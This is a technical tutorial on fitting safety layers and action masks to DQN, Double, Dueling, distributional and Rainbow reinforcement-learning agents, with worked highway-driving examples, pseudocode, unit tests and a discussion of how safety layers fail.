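| Amidar | 286 | 193 | 172 |
| Breakout | 562 | 416 | 434 |
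| Crazy Climber | 124,632 | 108,962 | 102,264 |
| Freeway | 36 | 27 | 24 |
| James Bond | 1,276 | 932 | 862 |
| Qbert | 17,464 | 13,478 | 13,867 |

Removing only the guarded backup lowered the score by 13 to 33 per cent. In four games, the execution filter alone kept less than a third of the Guardian's total benefit. In Breakout and Qbert, the agent scored slightly lower with the filter alone than with no Guardian, as one would expect if the filter blocks actions but the values are still computed as if the agent could take them.

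A separate comparison on five games also favoured the full method. Agents with an execution-only mask scored 1 to 30 per cent higher than agents with no guard, and agents using the full method scored 11 to 120 per cent higher than those with the mask. In *Seaquest*, agents using the full method played a median of 9,634 steps before breaking a rule, while the median for every alternative, including the mask, was at most 4,156.

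The individual scores deserve some caution because the tables give only one per game, with no measure of spread. The same full method scored 14,627 on Qbert in one comparison and 17,464 in the other, a difference larger than the gap between the full method and the execution-only mask on that game. The consistent direction of the gaps across games is better evidence than the size of any one gap, but the results come from a more complicated learner than a DQN.

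### What to record after an override

If the layer replaces or projects actions instead of masking them, the buffer can record an overridden step in four ways. Suppose the car proposes accelerating, the layer makes it brake, the reward is 1, and the best allowed value in the next state is 4. The target is 4.6, as before. Any penalty for disallowed proposals is 2.

| Record | Target for accelerating | Target for braking |
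|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | 4.6 | None |
| Proposed action with penalty | 2.6 | None |
| Executed action | None | 4.6 |
| Both | 2.6 | 4.6 |

The next state is always the one the car reached by braking. The last method stores two transitions, one for the executed action with the ordinary reward and one for the proposed action with the penalty. With masking, the proposed and executed actions are the same, so there is no need to choose which one to store.

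Recording the proposed action treats the layer as part of the environment. In the earlier example, the layer replaces accelerating and changing lane with braking, so their outputs would fall from 7 and 5 to 3, the value of braking. The highest output would then be the 4 for keeping speed, so an unrestricted maximum does little harm in the long run. Krasowski and colleagues cite an analysis in which Gros and colleagues found no need to change Q-learning when the buffer records proposed actions.

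This method's weakness is that the buffer misrepresents what accelerating does. Because a neural network uses the same weights for many states, the error can also affect its estimate of the value of accelerating in nearby states where it is allowed. If the designer later changes the fallback, the old transitions still reflect the previous one.

Recording the executed action avoids both problems, because the recorded result did come from braking. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends training the value network on executed actions, and the shielded DQN of Hashimoto and colleagues stores only those. But the network then gets no training data for disallowed actions, so the maximum in the target must be restricted to allowed ones.

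The action choice needs a mask as well. Without one, if the untrained network outputs 7 for accelerating, no transition in the buffer lowers that value, so the agent may keep selecting accelerating and triggering the fallback. Masking solves this problem, as does giving the safety layer a full list of actions ranked by Q-value. Recording both the proposed and the executed action can also solve it, because the penalised transition lowers the output for accelerating.

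The safety layer may also execute an action that the DQN cannot choose. In the benchmark, the fallback controller could choose any value in a continuous range, so Krasowski and colleagues could not record its actions for agents with discrete outputs. A highway agent has the same problem if the layer can brake harder than the agent's "brake" action. The designer can add hard braking as an output or record the agent's proposed action on steps where the layer brakes hard.

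*Safety Filtering While Training* (2024) distinguishes a constant penalty for replaced actions from one proportional to the size of the correction. The proportional penalty requires a measure of distance between actions, so a constant penalty is simpler for a DQN. If the substitute is one of the agent's available actions, the penalty does not change the best achievable return, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the substitute itself.

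### Results for the four methods

On the quadrotor task, Krasowski and colleagues compared the four methods with both random replacement and projection. Averaged over their five algorithms, recording the proposed action with a penalty gave the highest reward and the fewest interventions for both types of layer. Its average reward was also higher than that of the agents without a layer. Recording the executed action, or both actions, helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement.

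That average is a poor guide for a DQN. PPO is on-policy, so it assumes its training data come from its current policy. This assumption fails if the buffer contains a substitute action that the policy did not choose. With random replacement, recording the executed action lowered the reward of discrete PPO from −0.13 to −0.42 and raised its intervention rate from 2 to 82 per cent. DQN is off-policy because its target uses the best next action regardless of how the agent chose the recorded one. TD3, which is also off-policy, received a reward of −0.19 when proposed actions were recorded and −0.18 when executed ones were.

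The DQN's own average rewards after training were as follows.

| Record | Random replacement | Projection |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | −0.05 | −0.09 |
| Proposed action with penalty | −0.06 | −0.05 |
| Executed action | −0.07 | −0.06 |
| Both | −0.07 | −0.05 |

With random replacement, the four methods' results were within 0.02 of each other, with standard deviations of up to 0.03, so there is no good reason to prefer one method. With projection, recording only the proposed action was the worst method. Its layer intervened on 12 per cent of steps, while the other three methods reduced interventions to almost zero. Its reward also varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.06.

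Krasowski and colleagues recommend using the penalty where possible and training on the executed action only with off-policy algorithms. They add that a penalty may need careful tuning in other environments, or may fail because the agent finds an unintended way to collect reward. For a DQN, training on executed actions with masking and a restricted target is a sound default because it leaves the reward unchanged and the buffer records the actions actually taken. If the layer can only replace actions after the agent has chosen, adding a penalised transition for the proposed action is reasonable.

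### Why convergence results carry over

A layer and its environment together form a new decision process. Let $\pi_r(\tilde a \mid s)$ be the probability that the layer substitutes $\tilde a$ for a disallowed action. Krasowski and colleagues write the new transition function as

$$P_\varphi(s' \mid s,a) = \begin{cases} P(s' \mid s,a) & \text{if } \varphi(s,a) = 1 \\ \sum_{\tilde a} \pi_r(\tilde a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, \tilde a) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

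The reward changes in the same way. If the layer randomly chooses between keeping speed and braking, proposing to accelerate has the average result of those two actions. With masking, the new process lacks the disallowed actions.

Alshiekh and colleagues use this construction to argue that any algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges behind a shield. Their argument has two requirements. The first is the fixed override rule mentioned earlier, under which the probabilities of the substitute actions may depend on the state and the proposed action, but not on time. A fallback that brakes gently early in training and hard later would change the environment's dynamics while the network is learning.

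Second, the learner must receive the shield's state as input, such as the timer in the water tank example. If the tank is half full and the agent proposes closing the valve, the valve closes only if it has been open long enough. A network that receives only the water level gets the same input in both cases and learns a mixture of the two results. Adding the timer as an input lets it distinguish them. For the same reason, if a shield tracks the risk already taken in a run, the learner needs the remaining risk budget as an input.

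The agent needs no extra input when the safety layer's test uses only what the agent already observes. An example is a highway test based on the gaps and closing speeds in the car's state.

The restricted target also has a convergence proof of its own. Cai and colleagues define the update as an operator on Q-functions:

$$(\mathcal{T}Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\left[\max_{a' \in A_\varphi(s')} Q(s',a')\right]$$

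If two Q-functions differ by at most $d$ for every state and action, their maxima over the same set of allowed actions also differ by at most $d$. An update multiplies each maximum by $\gamma$ and adds the same reward, so the updated functions differ by at most $\gamma d$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a difference of 10 shrinks to at most 9, then 8.1. Repeated updates therefore converge to the same Q-function from any starting point, and choosing the allowed action with the highest value in that function is optimal under the restriction. The proof requires at least one allowed action in every next state, since otherwise the maximum does not exist.

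The result also requires a fixed safety test. *RECREG* (2026) proves the same result for its own shield, then considers a safe set that the agent is still learning. The update then uses the current estimate of the set and approaches the intended operator only as the policy that defines the set converges. The adaptive shield of Brorholt and colleagues changes every 1,000 episodes, so the learner also faces a new problem after each change. If the changes stop, the usual argument applies from then on.

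A policy may still be poor after training converges, because a layer that blocks useful actions lowers the best return the agent can achieve. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that this loss disappears if the filter is perfect, meaning that it guarantees safety and blocks no more than necessary. A policy that is optimal with such a filter during training is also the best safe policy when it runs behind the same filter afterwards. The result extends to policies that are close to optimal, but it does not cover training with one filter and deploying with another.

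Q-learning with a table converges only if the agent also keeps trying every allowed action in every state. A DQN has no general guarantee of convergence, with or without a safety layer, because its network only approximates the table. The argument shows that a fixed layer adds no new theoretical obstacle, but a particular DQN may still fail to train.

### The complete training loop

The algorithm below combines masking, executed actions and the restricted target. The state $s$ must include any timer or budget that the safety test uses. The agent needs the next state's mask to choose its next action, so the algorithm computes the mask once and stores it in the buffer. Recomputing the masks for a batch of 64 transitions with four actions would take 256 safety tests. If the safety test changes during training, the stored masks become outdated, and the program should recompute them for every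 batch, as Constrained DQN does.

If no action passes the safety test, the mask allows only the fallback action, which must be one of the network's outputs. Without this action, the maximum would be over an empty set, which can produce an infinite target and ruin the network. If an episode stops only because of a time limit, the target still includes the value of the next state, because the car could have continued driving. A Double DQN needs a different target calculation.

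```text
function MASK(s):
    for each action a:
        M[a] ← φ(s, a)                    # 1 = allowed, 0 = disallowed
    if every M[a] = 0:
        M[fallback(s)] ← 1                # also log this as a failure of the test
    return M

initialise Q-network weights θ
θ⁻ ← θ                                    # target network
B ← empty replay buffer
s ← initial state
M ← MASK(s)

for each training step:

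    # choose and execute an allowed action
    with probability ε:
        a ← random action with M[a] = 1
    otherwise:
        a ← action with the highest Q(s, a; θ) among those with M[a] = 1
    execute a
    observe reward r, next state s', terminated, time_limit

    # record the executed action and the NEXT state's mask
    M' ← MASK(s')
    add (s, a, r, s', M', terminated) to B

    # update the network
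    if B contains enough transitions:
        draw a random batch from B
        for each (s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i, M'_i, terminated_i) in the batch:
            if terminated_i:
                y_i ← r_i
            else:
                y_i ← r_i + γ · max of Q(s'_i, a'; θ⁻) over a' with M'_i[a'] = 1
        adjust θ to reduce the mean of (y_i − Q(s_i, a_i; θ))²,
            treating every y_i as a constant
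    at set intervals: θ⁻ ← θ

    # continue or start a new episode
    if terminated or time_limit:
        s ← initial state
        M ← MASK(s)
    else:
        s ← s'
        M ← M'
```

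## Fitting the layer to Double, Dueling and distributional networks

Double, Dueling and distributional DQNs can all use the same safety test as a plain DQN, but each must apply the mask at a different point in its calculation.

The examples below continue the one from the previous section. The reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the layer allows only keeping speed or braking in the new state.

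### Double DQN

A plain DQN tends to overestimate action values because it uses the same outputs to choose the next action and to value it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) found that DQN's estimates on six Atari games ended up well above the returns its policies achieved. In two games with extreme overestimates, the scores fell when the overestimation began.

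Their remedy splits the two jobs. The online network, which is the Q-network in training, chooses the next action, and the target network supplies its value. With a safety layer, the choice must cover only the allowed actions:

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a' \in A_\varphi(s')} Q(s', a'; \theta), \qquad y = r + \gamma\, Q(s', a^*; \theta^-)$$

Suppose the two networks give these values in the new state:

| Action | Online network | Target network | Allowed |
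|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 3.5 | 4 | Yes |
| Accelerate | 6 | 7 | No |
| Brake | 3.8 | 3 | Yes |
| Change lane left | 4.5 | 5 | No |

The online network prefers braking among the allowed actions, and the target network values braking at 3, so the target is $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$. Small programming errors give other results:

| Error | Action chosen | Target |
|---|---|---|
| No mask | Accelerate | 7.3 |
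| Mask of the previous state, where the left lane was free | Change lane left | 5.5 |
| Target network makes the choice | Keep speed | 4.6 |

The last error turns the agent back into a plain DQN with masking. The agent trains normally, but any of its results reported as Double DQN results are mislabelled.

In the training loop of the previous section, two lines replace the line that takes the maximum:

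```text
a* ← action with the highest Q(s'_i, a'; θ) among those with M'_i[a'] = 1
y_i ← r_i + γ · Q(s'_i, a*; θ⁻)
```

*Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading* (2026) uses this masked rule for a currency-trading agent. The agent also explores only among legal actions, and its buffer stores the masks of both the current and the next state. A later check can still reject an order that the mask allowed. The environment then holds the current position and flags a violation, while the buffer keeps the original order. Designers who use a mask may therefore still have to choose which action to record.

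Other descriptions are ambiguous. *Comparing Reinforcement Learning and Human Learning using the Game of Hidden Rules* (Pulick, Menkov and colleagues, 2023) describes a masked DQN that learns to clear pieces from a board. The text gives the Double rule, but the pseudocode takes an ordinary maximum over the target network's values, with no explicit mask. The mask also excludes wrong moves made since the last correct one. The stored features omit these moves, so a program could not rebuild the full mask from the buffer.

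Ali, Tirel and Hashim (2025), in *Novel Multi-Agent Action Masked Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Industrial Assembly Lines*, set the Q-values of infeasible actions to minus infinity both when the agent acts and when it computes the loss. In a Double DQN, the minus infinity should affect only the choice of action. If the program masks the target network's outputs but not the online network's, the online network chooses the masked action, accelerating, and the target becomes minus infinity. That error is easy to notice, whereas a target of 7.3 looks reasonable.

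A mask also reduces the overestimation that Double DQN is designed to correct. If $m$ actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, van Hasselt and colleagues show that the highest estimate is too high by $(m-1)/(m+1)$ on average. This is 0.6 for four actions and 0.33 for two. With only one allowed action, the masked Double and plain targets are identical. Double DQN therefore has less to correct behind a strict layer than behind a permissive one, although how much less depends on the real errors.

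### A target rule, not an architecture

Double DQN adds no network, layer or weight to DQN. Van Hasselt and colleagues used the target network for the second estimate because DQN already had one. A plain DQN and a Double DQN can have identical structures, and their saved files would then differ only in the trained weights. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) describes Double Q-learning as a change to the bootstrap target and Dueling as a change to the network architecture.

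Some papers blur the distinction between target rule and network structure. In *A Controlled Study of Double DQN and Dueling DQN Under Cross-Environment Transfer*, Nasir, Dossa and colleagues (2026) moved a Double agent and a Dueling agent from a pole-balancing task to a lunar-landing task and attributed the difference between them to "architectural inductive bias". They describe the Double rule only for the Double agent, so the two agents may have differed in both target rule and structure. The paper also gives the transferred Double agent's validation reward as −60 in one section and 182.6 in another.

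If a Double DQN commits fewer violations than a plain DQN behind the same layer, and everything else is equal, the improvement is due to the target rule. A Dueling Double DQN changes both the target rule and the network architecture, so comparing it only with a plain DQN cannot show how much each change contributed to any improvement.

In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) point out that the target network in Double DQN is a delayed copy of the online network, so the two share many errors and some overestimation remains. Their agent trains two Q-functions as separate output heads on a shared network. Each head chooses the actions for its own target, and the other head evaluates them. The agent outperformed Double DQN on 47 of 57 Atari games. A safety layer would need to mask both heads when they choose actions for their targets, and also mask the average of the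 two heads, which the agent uses to act.

*Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method* (2025) takes the lower of two networks' values for each action, then the maximum over the safe actions. The mask should be applied when taking this maximum. If the two columns above came from such networks, keeping speed would have a value of 3.5 and braking a value of 3, so the target would be 4.15.

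### Dueling DQN

In many states, the choice of action hardly matters. On an empty road, keeping speed and changing lane lead to similar returns, yet a plain DQN has to learn each value separately. *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) explains that an agent that has a bad experience in an unpromising state lowers only the value of the action it took, so it keeps returning to that state until every action there has led to a bad result.

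Wang, Schaul and colleagues (2015), in *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, split the end of the network into two streams. One outputs a single number $V(s)$ for the state, and the other outputs an advantage $A(s,a)$ for each action. The network combines them as

$$Q(s,a) = V(s) + A(s,a) - \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{a'} A(s,a')$$

where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions. Without the subtracted average, the network could add 10 to $V$ and take 10 from every advantage without changing any Q-value, so the two streams would have no fixed meaning. The target rule stays the same, and a Dueling network can use either the plain or the Double target.

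Wang and colleagues compared Dueling and ordinary networks in a test with known values. The two learned equally fast with five actions, but the Dueling network learned faster when extra actions that did nothing brought the total to 10 or 20. The highway agent has only four actions, so the benefit may be small.

The safest place for the mask is after the formula, on the finished Q-values. However, a programmer might also think of averaging the advantages over allowed actions only. Wang and colleagues did not consider masks, but the effect follows from their formula. Suppose $V = 5$ and the raw advantages are as follows:

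| Action | Raw advantage | Q, average over all four | Q, average over allowed two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | −1 | 4 | 5.5 |
| Accelerate | 3 | 8 | Disallowed |
| Brake | −2 | 3 | 4.5 |
| Change lane left | 0 | 5 | Disallowed |

The four advantages average 0, and the two allowed ones average −1.5. Switching to the second average raises both allowed values by 1.5. The car keeps its speed either way, so its behaviour in this state would not reveal the difference.

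The difference matters during learning. Suppose the vehicle on the left falls back and the layer now allows the lane change too. The average over the three allowed actions is then −1, so the value of keeping speed drops from 5.5 to 5. If the layer then allows all four actions, the value drops to 4. But the true value of keeping speed depends on what happens afterwards, not on which other actions the layer allowed at that moment.

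With the same advantages, the network would need a state value of 3.5, 4 or 5, depending on the mask, to output a value of 4 for keeping speed in all three cases. It has to learn a jump in $V$ wherever the result of the safety test changes. This is hard because its inputs, such as gaps and speeds, change only slightly at these points. The jumps can also weaken the sharing between similar states that the Dueling structure is meant to provide.

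The errors can also enter the targets. If the program averages over allowed actions to compute the next state's value but over all actions to compute the current estimate, the plain masked target rises from 4.6 to $1 + 0.9 \times 5.5 = 5.95$. A designer who still wants the restricted average must use it in every calculation, which requires the masks of both states.

One argument for the restricted average is that the layer blocks accelerating in this state, so no transition directly corrects that action's advantage. If that output drifts from 3 to 7, the average over all four actions rises by 1, and the values of keeping speed and braking both fall by 1 until training corrects them. Since both fall equally, the choice between them is unaffected. This error seems preferable to the jumps that the restricted average causes whenever the mask changes, but the case for accepting it would be weaker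 if the safe action set rarely changed.

The structure also changes the values of actions that the car never takes. For example, a training step might raise the value of keeping speed. If training could adjust the two streams' outputs directly, a step that raised $V$ by 0.1 would also raise the advantage of keeping speed by 0.075 and lower that of every other action by 0.025. The Q-value of keeping speed would rise by 0.175 and that of accelerating by 0.075, even though the car did not accelerate. An unmasked maximum would pass this untested value on to earlier states.

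Another common error is to write minus infinity into the advantages before averaging them. The average is then minus infinity, and subtracting it makes the value of every allowed action plus infinity.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) presents an alternative formula that subtracts the highest advantage instead of the average. The same reasoning applies. Keeping speed is worth 1 if the formula subtracts the highest of all four advantages, and 5 if it subtracts the highest of the two allowed ones.

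### Distributional DQN

An ordinary Q-value is an average, so it is the same for a certain return of 4 and a gamble with a mean return of 4. Bellemare, Dabney and Munos (2017), in *A Distributional Perspective on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to estimate the whole distribution of returns. They wanted to make learning more stable, and their agent still chose the action with the highest mean return.

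The best-known distributional network is C51, which fixes 51 possible returns, called atoms, and outputs a probability for each atom and action. With four actions, this makes 204 outputs. *On Practical Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists the update in steps. The program computes each next action's mean, chooses the highest, discounts that action's possible returns, adds the reward, and fits the result back onto the fixed atoms. The mask belongs in the second step, where the program chooses the highest mean.

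Suppose the network estimates these distributions in the new state:

| Action | Possible returns | Mean | Average of worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep speed | 6 (90%), −14 (10%) | 4 | −14 |
| Accelerate | 8 (95%), −12 (5%) | 7 | −2 |
| Brake | 3 (100%) | 3 | 3 |
| Change lane left | 7 (90%), −13 (10%) | 5 | −13 |

Keeping speed has the highest mean return among the allowed actions, so the target distribution has a 90 per cent chance of $1 + 0.9 \times 6 = 6.4$ and a 10 per cent chance of $1 - 0.9 \times 14 = -11.6$. Its mean is 4.6, the same as the masked target of a plain DQN.

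Masking the 204 outputs, rather than the four action means, causes errors. If the program sets all probabilities of a disallowed action to zero, the action's mean is also zero, so it ranks above any allowed action with a negative mean. If the program sets all the raw outputs for that action to minus infinity, the softmax function that turns them into probabilities is undefined.

The chosen distribution can also be unstable when two means are close. Bellemare and colleagues prove that with repeated exact updates, the means converge to the correct values but the distributions may not converge. *ES-C51* (2025) explains that when two actions have equal means but different spreads, a tiny change in the estimates can switch the target from the narrower distribution to the wider one. It replaces the strict maximum in the update with a softmax average over actions, which gradually concentrates on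 the best action. With a layer, that average must also exclude the disallowed actions.

### Risk-averse choices as a second safety mechanism

The last column of the table gives the conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure of tail risk. Here it is the average return in the worst 10 per cent of cases. An agent that maximises CVaR would brake, because braking has the highest value in the column, 3. As with the mean, the program computes CVaR for each action and then applies the mask.

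In this state, the risk-averse agent brakes even without a mask, so the layer has nothing to block. An agent that maximised the mean would have tried to accelerate. Risk aversion is a second safety mechanism. If a designer introduces a distributional network, a tail-risk choice and a safety layer together, a fall in collisions could come from any of them. To separate the effects of risk aversion and the layer, the designer needs to test the same distributional network with the mean and with the tail measure, each with the layer on and off.

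A low intervention rate for such an agent may mean that the network has learned to drive well, or only that the agent brakes often enough to avoid most situations where the layer would act.

The layer tests a safety constraint, while CVaR measures poor returns, which can come from a collision or just from an hour's delay behind a slow lorry. CVaR may also miss a real danger, because the layer keeps most collisions out of the replay buffer, so the estimated tail for disallowed actions is a guess.

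The target should select the next action by the same rule as the agent. If the car brakes because of the tail measure but the program chooses the next action for the target by its mean, the network learns a mean target of 4.6 for a policy that would receive 3.7. Even when the rules match, choosing the lowest tail risk at each step does not generally minimise the tail risk of the whole run, much as limiting the risk of each decision does not bound the risk of a run.

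The range of the atoms also matters. *Rainbow* (Hessel, Modayil and colleagues, 2017) used atoms from −10 to 10. With this range, the network would record returns of −14 and −1,000 both as −10, so the tail measure could not distinguish a minor loss from a catastrophe.

Widening the range without adding atoms spaces them further apart. If 51 atoms cover −1,000 to 10, they are 20.2 apart, and the two highest are −10.2 and 10. C51 represents a return between two atoms by dividing its probability between them according to distance, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (2017) illustrates. A guaranteed return of 3 becomes a 65 per cent chance of 10 and a 35 per cent chance of −10.2. The mean is still 3, but the average of the worst 10 per cent falls to −10.2, so the harmless braking action looks risky. The designer can use more atoms, or the quantile method from the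 2017 paper, which fixes the probabilities and learns the returns, so it needs no range.

### Multi-step returns across overrides

A multi-step target adds up several real rewards before it uses an estimate:

$$y = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \max_{a' \in A_\varphi(s_{t+n})} Q(s_{t+n}, a'; \theta^-)$$

With n-step returns, reward information reaches earlier states faster. The target uses the network's value estimate at $s_{t+n}$, so the mask must be the one for that state. Code adapted from a one-step DQN may still store the mask for $s_{t+1}$.

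Overrides cause a less visible problem. Suppose the car keeps its speed, then proposes accelerating, and the layer makes it brake instead. Keeping speed again would have been allowed and is worth 4, while braking is worth 3. If these estimates are accurate and the car acts well afterwards, the one-step target for the first action is $1 + 0.9 \times 4 = 4.6$. A three-step target includes the results of braking, so it is only $1 + 0.9 \times 3 = 3.7$. It undervalues the first action because a trained agent would avoid the fallback.

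Exploratory actions have the same effect in any DQN, but a fallback can repeat that effect every time the agent visits a state. The layer changed 12 per cent of actions in the quadrotor DQN with projection. If those changes were independent, about 23 per cent of three-step returns would contain an override after the first action. Overrides tend to come in groups, so the share would probably be lower, with more overrides in each affected return.

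One remedy is to end the sum at the first later override and use the value of the best allowed action in that state. This restores the target of 4.6 in the example, but it shortens returns where the layer is most active. A more gradual remedy is Retrace, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes as a low-variance method that can safely use data from any behaviour policy. Masking avoids the overrides and leaves only the ordinary effect of exploration.

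If the buffer also stores a penalised transition for each disallowed proposal, the multi-step reward sum must exclude that transition. Otherwise, with a discount factor of 0.9, a penalty of 2 on the second step lowers the first action's target by 1.8, even though the first action was allowed.

### Prioritised replay

Prioritised replay samples each transition with probability proportional to $|y - Q(s,a)|^\omega$, where $y - Q(s,a)$ is the current error and $\omega$ controls how strongly the error affects the probability. Hessel and colleagues used $\omega = 0.5$. New transitions start with the highest priority, so the network trains on them soon.

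The program must compute the priority from the masked target. In the Double DQN example, suppose the network already outputs the correct value of 3.7 for the first action. The error is zero, and the transition needs little further training. If the priority calculation omits the mask, the target is 7.3 and the error is 3.6, so the program will draw this transition six times as often as one with an error of 0.1. If the training target omits the mask too, the network will learn the wrong value faster because of this repetition.

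An infinite target also gives its transition an infinite priority, which can fill every batch with that transition or stop sampling. When the safety test changes during training, the stored priorities and masks become outdated.

Failures are scarce when a safety layer works well. Prioritised replay can help the network learn from the few that occur, since an unexpected collision usually produces a large error. But Hessel and colleagues note that it may also keep favouring transitions with random outcomes when there is little left to learn from them. A separate buffer with a fixed share of unsafe examples is more predictable, because that share does not depend on the network's errors.

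### Noisy networks

Noisy networks replace the random actions of ordinary exploration with random changes to the network's weights. The agent always takes the action with the highest output, but the noise sometimes changes which action that is. During training, the network learns how much noise to keep in different states. Hessel and colleagues set $\epsilon$, the probability of taking a random action, to zero when they used this method.

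The safety layer masks the noisy outputs before the agent takes the maximum. Any random steps used to fill the replay buffer at the start still need their own mask.

For a disallowed action, the noise may never fade. The network learns to ignore noise by training on an action's value, and behind a mask no transition trains the values of disallowed actions directly. The remaining noise cannot change what the car does under masking, but under replacement it can make the agent repeatedly propose accelerating. It can also distort a record of what the agent would have chosen without the mask, so the designer should measure those choices with the noise switched off. These effects follow from how the method works, and their size would have to be measured.

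### Rainbow

Rainbow combines Double Q-learning, a Dueling network, C51, three-step returns, prioritised replay and noisy networks. Without safety layers, Rainbow had a median score of 223 per cent of a human expert's on 57 Atari games, and DQN had 79 per cent.

Hessel and colleagues also removed one part at a time from the full agent. Prioritised replay and multi-step returns mattered most, and the full agent did better than either version without them in 53 of the 57 games. The distributional output came next, while removing the Dueling structure or the Double rule made little difference to the median. *Beyond The Rainbow* (2024) also ranks prioritised replay and multi-step learning first by effect. These two parts therefore need particularly careful checking when a layer replaces actions, since overrides and missing masks can disturb both.

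The Double rule may have had little effect because the highest atom was 10. Many of the real returns were above that, so the agent underestimated them. Hessel and colleagues suggest that this offset the usual overestimation, and that the Double rule may matter more with a wider range of values. The limit would also partly hide the effect of a missing mask, because even a badly wrong estimate for accelerating could not exceed 10.

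From their formulas, the masked version of the update has five steps:

1. Add up the rewards of up to three steps, stopping early at an override, and take the mask of the state where the sum ends.
2. Use the online network to compute each action's mean return in that state, and choose the highest among the allowed actions.
3. Take the target network's distribution for the chosen action, discount it, and add the summed rewards.
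4. Fit the result onto the atoms and train the online network towards it.
5. Set the transition's priority from the same loss.

Restricting the Dueling average to allowed actions does more harm in Rainbow than in an ordinary Dueling network because it can change the ranking of the actions. Rainbow subtracts a separate average for each atom before applying the softmax, so changing these averages doesn't shift all action values equally.

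Suppose there are only three atoms, −10, 0 and 10. Keeping speed has probabilities of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5, which gives a mean of 1. Braking has 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, which gives a mean of 0. If the disallowed actions have high raw outputs at −10, leaving them out of the average raises the output of both allowed actions at that atom. A rise of 0.69 doubles the atom's weight before rescaling makes the probabilities add up to 1. The mean of keeping speed becomes −2.1 and that of braking −0.9, so the car brakes instead of keeping speed. With Rainbow, the average should therefore always cover all actions.

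### Tests for each variant

A programmer can catch many of these errors by setting the final Q-values of all disallowed actions to a million in both networks and repeating a single update. The chosen action, the target and the priority should not change. In a Dueling network, the programmer has to replace the values after the averaging. In a distributional network, the programmer instead puts all of a disallowed action's probability on the highest atom.

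This test misses some mistakes, such as letting the target network choose the action in a Double DQN. The table adds a specific test for each variant.

| Variant | Mask position | Common bug | Unit test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double | Online network's choice in the next state | No mask, or target network makes the choice | The example values give 3.7, not 7.3 or 4.6 |
| Dueling | Finished Q-values | Average covers only allowed actions | Changing the mask leaves the value of keeping speed at 4 |
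| Distributional, mean | Mean of each action | Zero probabilities for disallowed actions | With only negative allowed means, the choice is still allowed |
| Distributional, tail risk | Tail measure of each action | Agent uses the tail measure, target uses the mean | The example gives braking and a target mean of 3.7 |
| Multi-step | State where the estimate begins | Mask of the state after the first action | Two different masks, and only the later one affects the target |
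| Prioritised replay | Target used for the priority | Priority from an unmasked target | An estimate equal to the masked target gives the minimum priority |
| Noisy network | Noisy outputs before the choice | Unmasked random steps at the start | 10,000 noisy choices in one state include no disallowed action |
| Rainbow | Mean returns, when acting and in the target | Restricted average for each atom | Changing the mask leaves every distribution unchanged |

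## How safety layers fail and how to detect it

Even if the program in the previous sections has no bugs, the car can still crash, because the safety layer relies on its model, observations, arithmetic and specification, and any of these can be wrong. The layer can also be so strict that the car makes no progress.

### A model that omits real behaviour

Suppose the highway test assumes that the vehicle ahead never brakes harder than 4 metres per second squared. Both vehicles drive at 30 metres per second, and the agent's car reacts after one second and then brakes at 4, so it needs a gap of 30 metres. If the vehicle ahead brakes at 6 instead, it stops after 75 metres. The agent's car still takes 142.5 metres to stop, so it needs a gap of 67.5 metres, and if it follows at 40 metres it passes the test but crashes.

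A worst-case shield needs no probabilities, but its model must include every real transition. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (Carr, Junges and colleagues, 2022) proves that adding impossible transitions does no harm if the shield only has to avoid bad states. If the shield must also keep a goal reachable, the model must contain exactly the real transitions, because the model's only route to the goal might otherwise depend on an impossible one.

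This failure can be detected by observing a transition that the model rules out, such as a vehicle braking at 6. Krasowski and colleagues describe earlier work in which a monitor checks each transition against the model. A later version held several candidate models and stayed safe as long as one of them was correct. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) rewrites the shield's specification when the environment breaks an assumption.

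A monitor on the car may detect the hard braking too late to prevent that crash, so it is worth first running the same check on recorded traffic and widening the model's bounds wherever the recordings exceed them.

### States with no allowed action

A worst-case shield always leaves at least one allowed action while its assumptions hold. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls this property non-blocking. If the shield blocks every action, an assumption has failed. The run may have started outside the safe set, the environment may have behaved in a way the model doesn't allow, or an observation may have been wrong.

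Combining tests can also leave no allowed action, even when each test alone always leaves one. For example, a test for the vehicle ahead may allow only braking, while a test for a vehicle close behind forbids it. The designer can compute one safe set for all three vehicles together, or decide in advance which test takes priority.

This failure can occur without raising an error. If a program sets all four Q-values to minus infinity, the argmax function in the Python library NumPy selects the first action in the list, which is keeping speed in the running example. The fallback and log entry in the training loop above prevent this.

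### Wrong, delayed or corrupted observations

A safety test receives measurements, not the true state. Suppose the car is closing at 10 metres per second, which requires 12.5 metres of braking, and the sensor reports a gap of 14 metres with an error of up to 2. The test passes at 14 metres, but the real gap may be 12. The usual remedy is to allow an action only if it passes in every state that fits the observation:

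$$\varphi(X,a) = \min_{s \in X} \varphi(s,a)$$

where $X$ is the set of possible states. Carr and colleagues build their shields this way, updating $X$ after each action and observation. In one of their tasks, the agent had to evade a robot that it could not always see. When the shield blocked two directions because the robot might have been there, the agent could scan the grid, which shrank $X$. An action that gathers information can therefore reduce caution without reducing safety.

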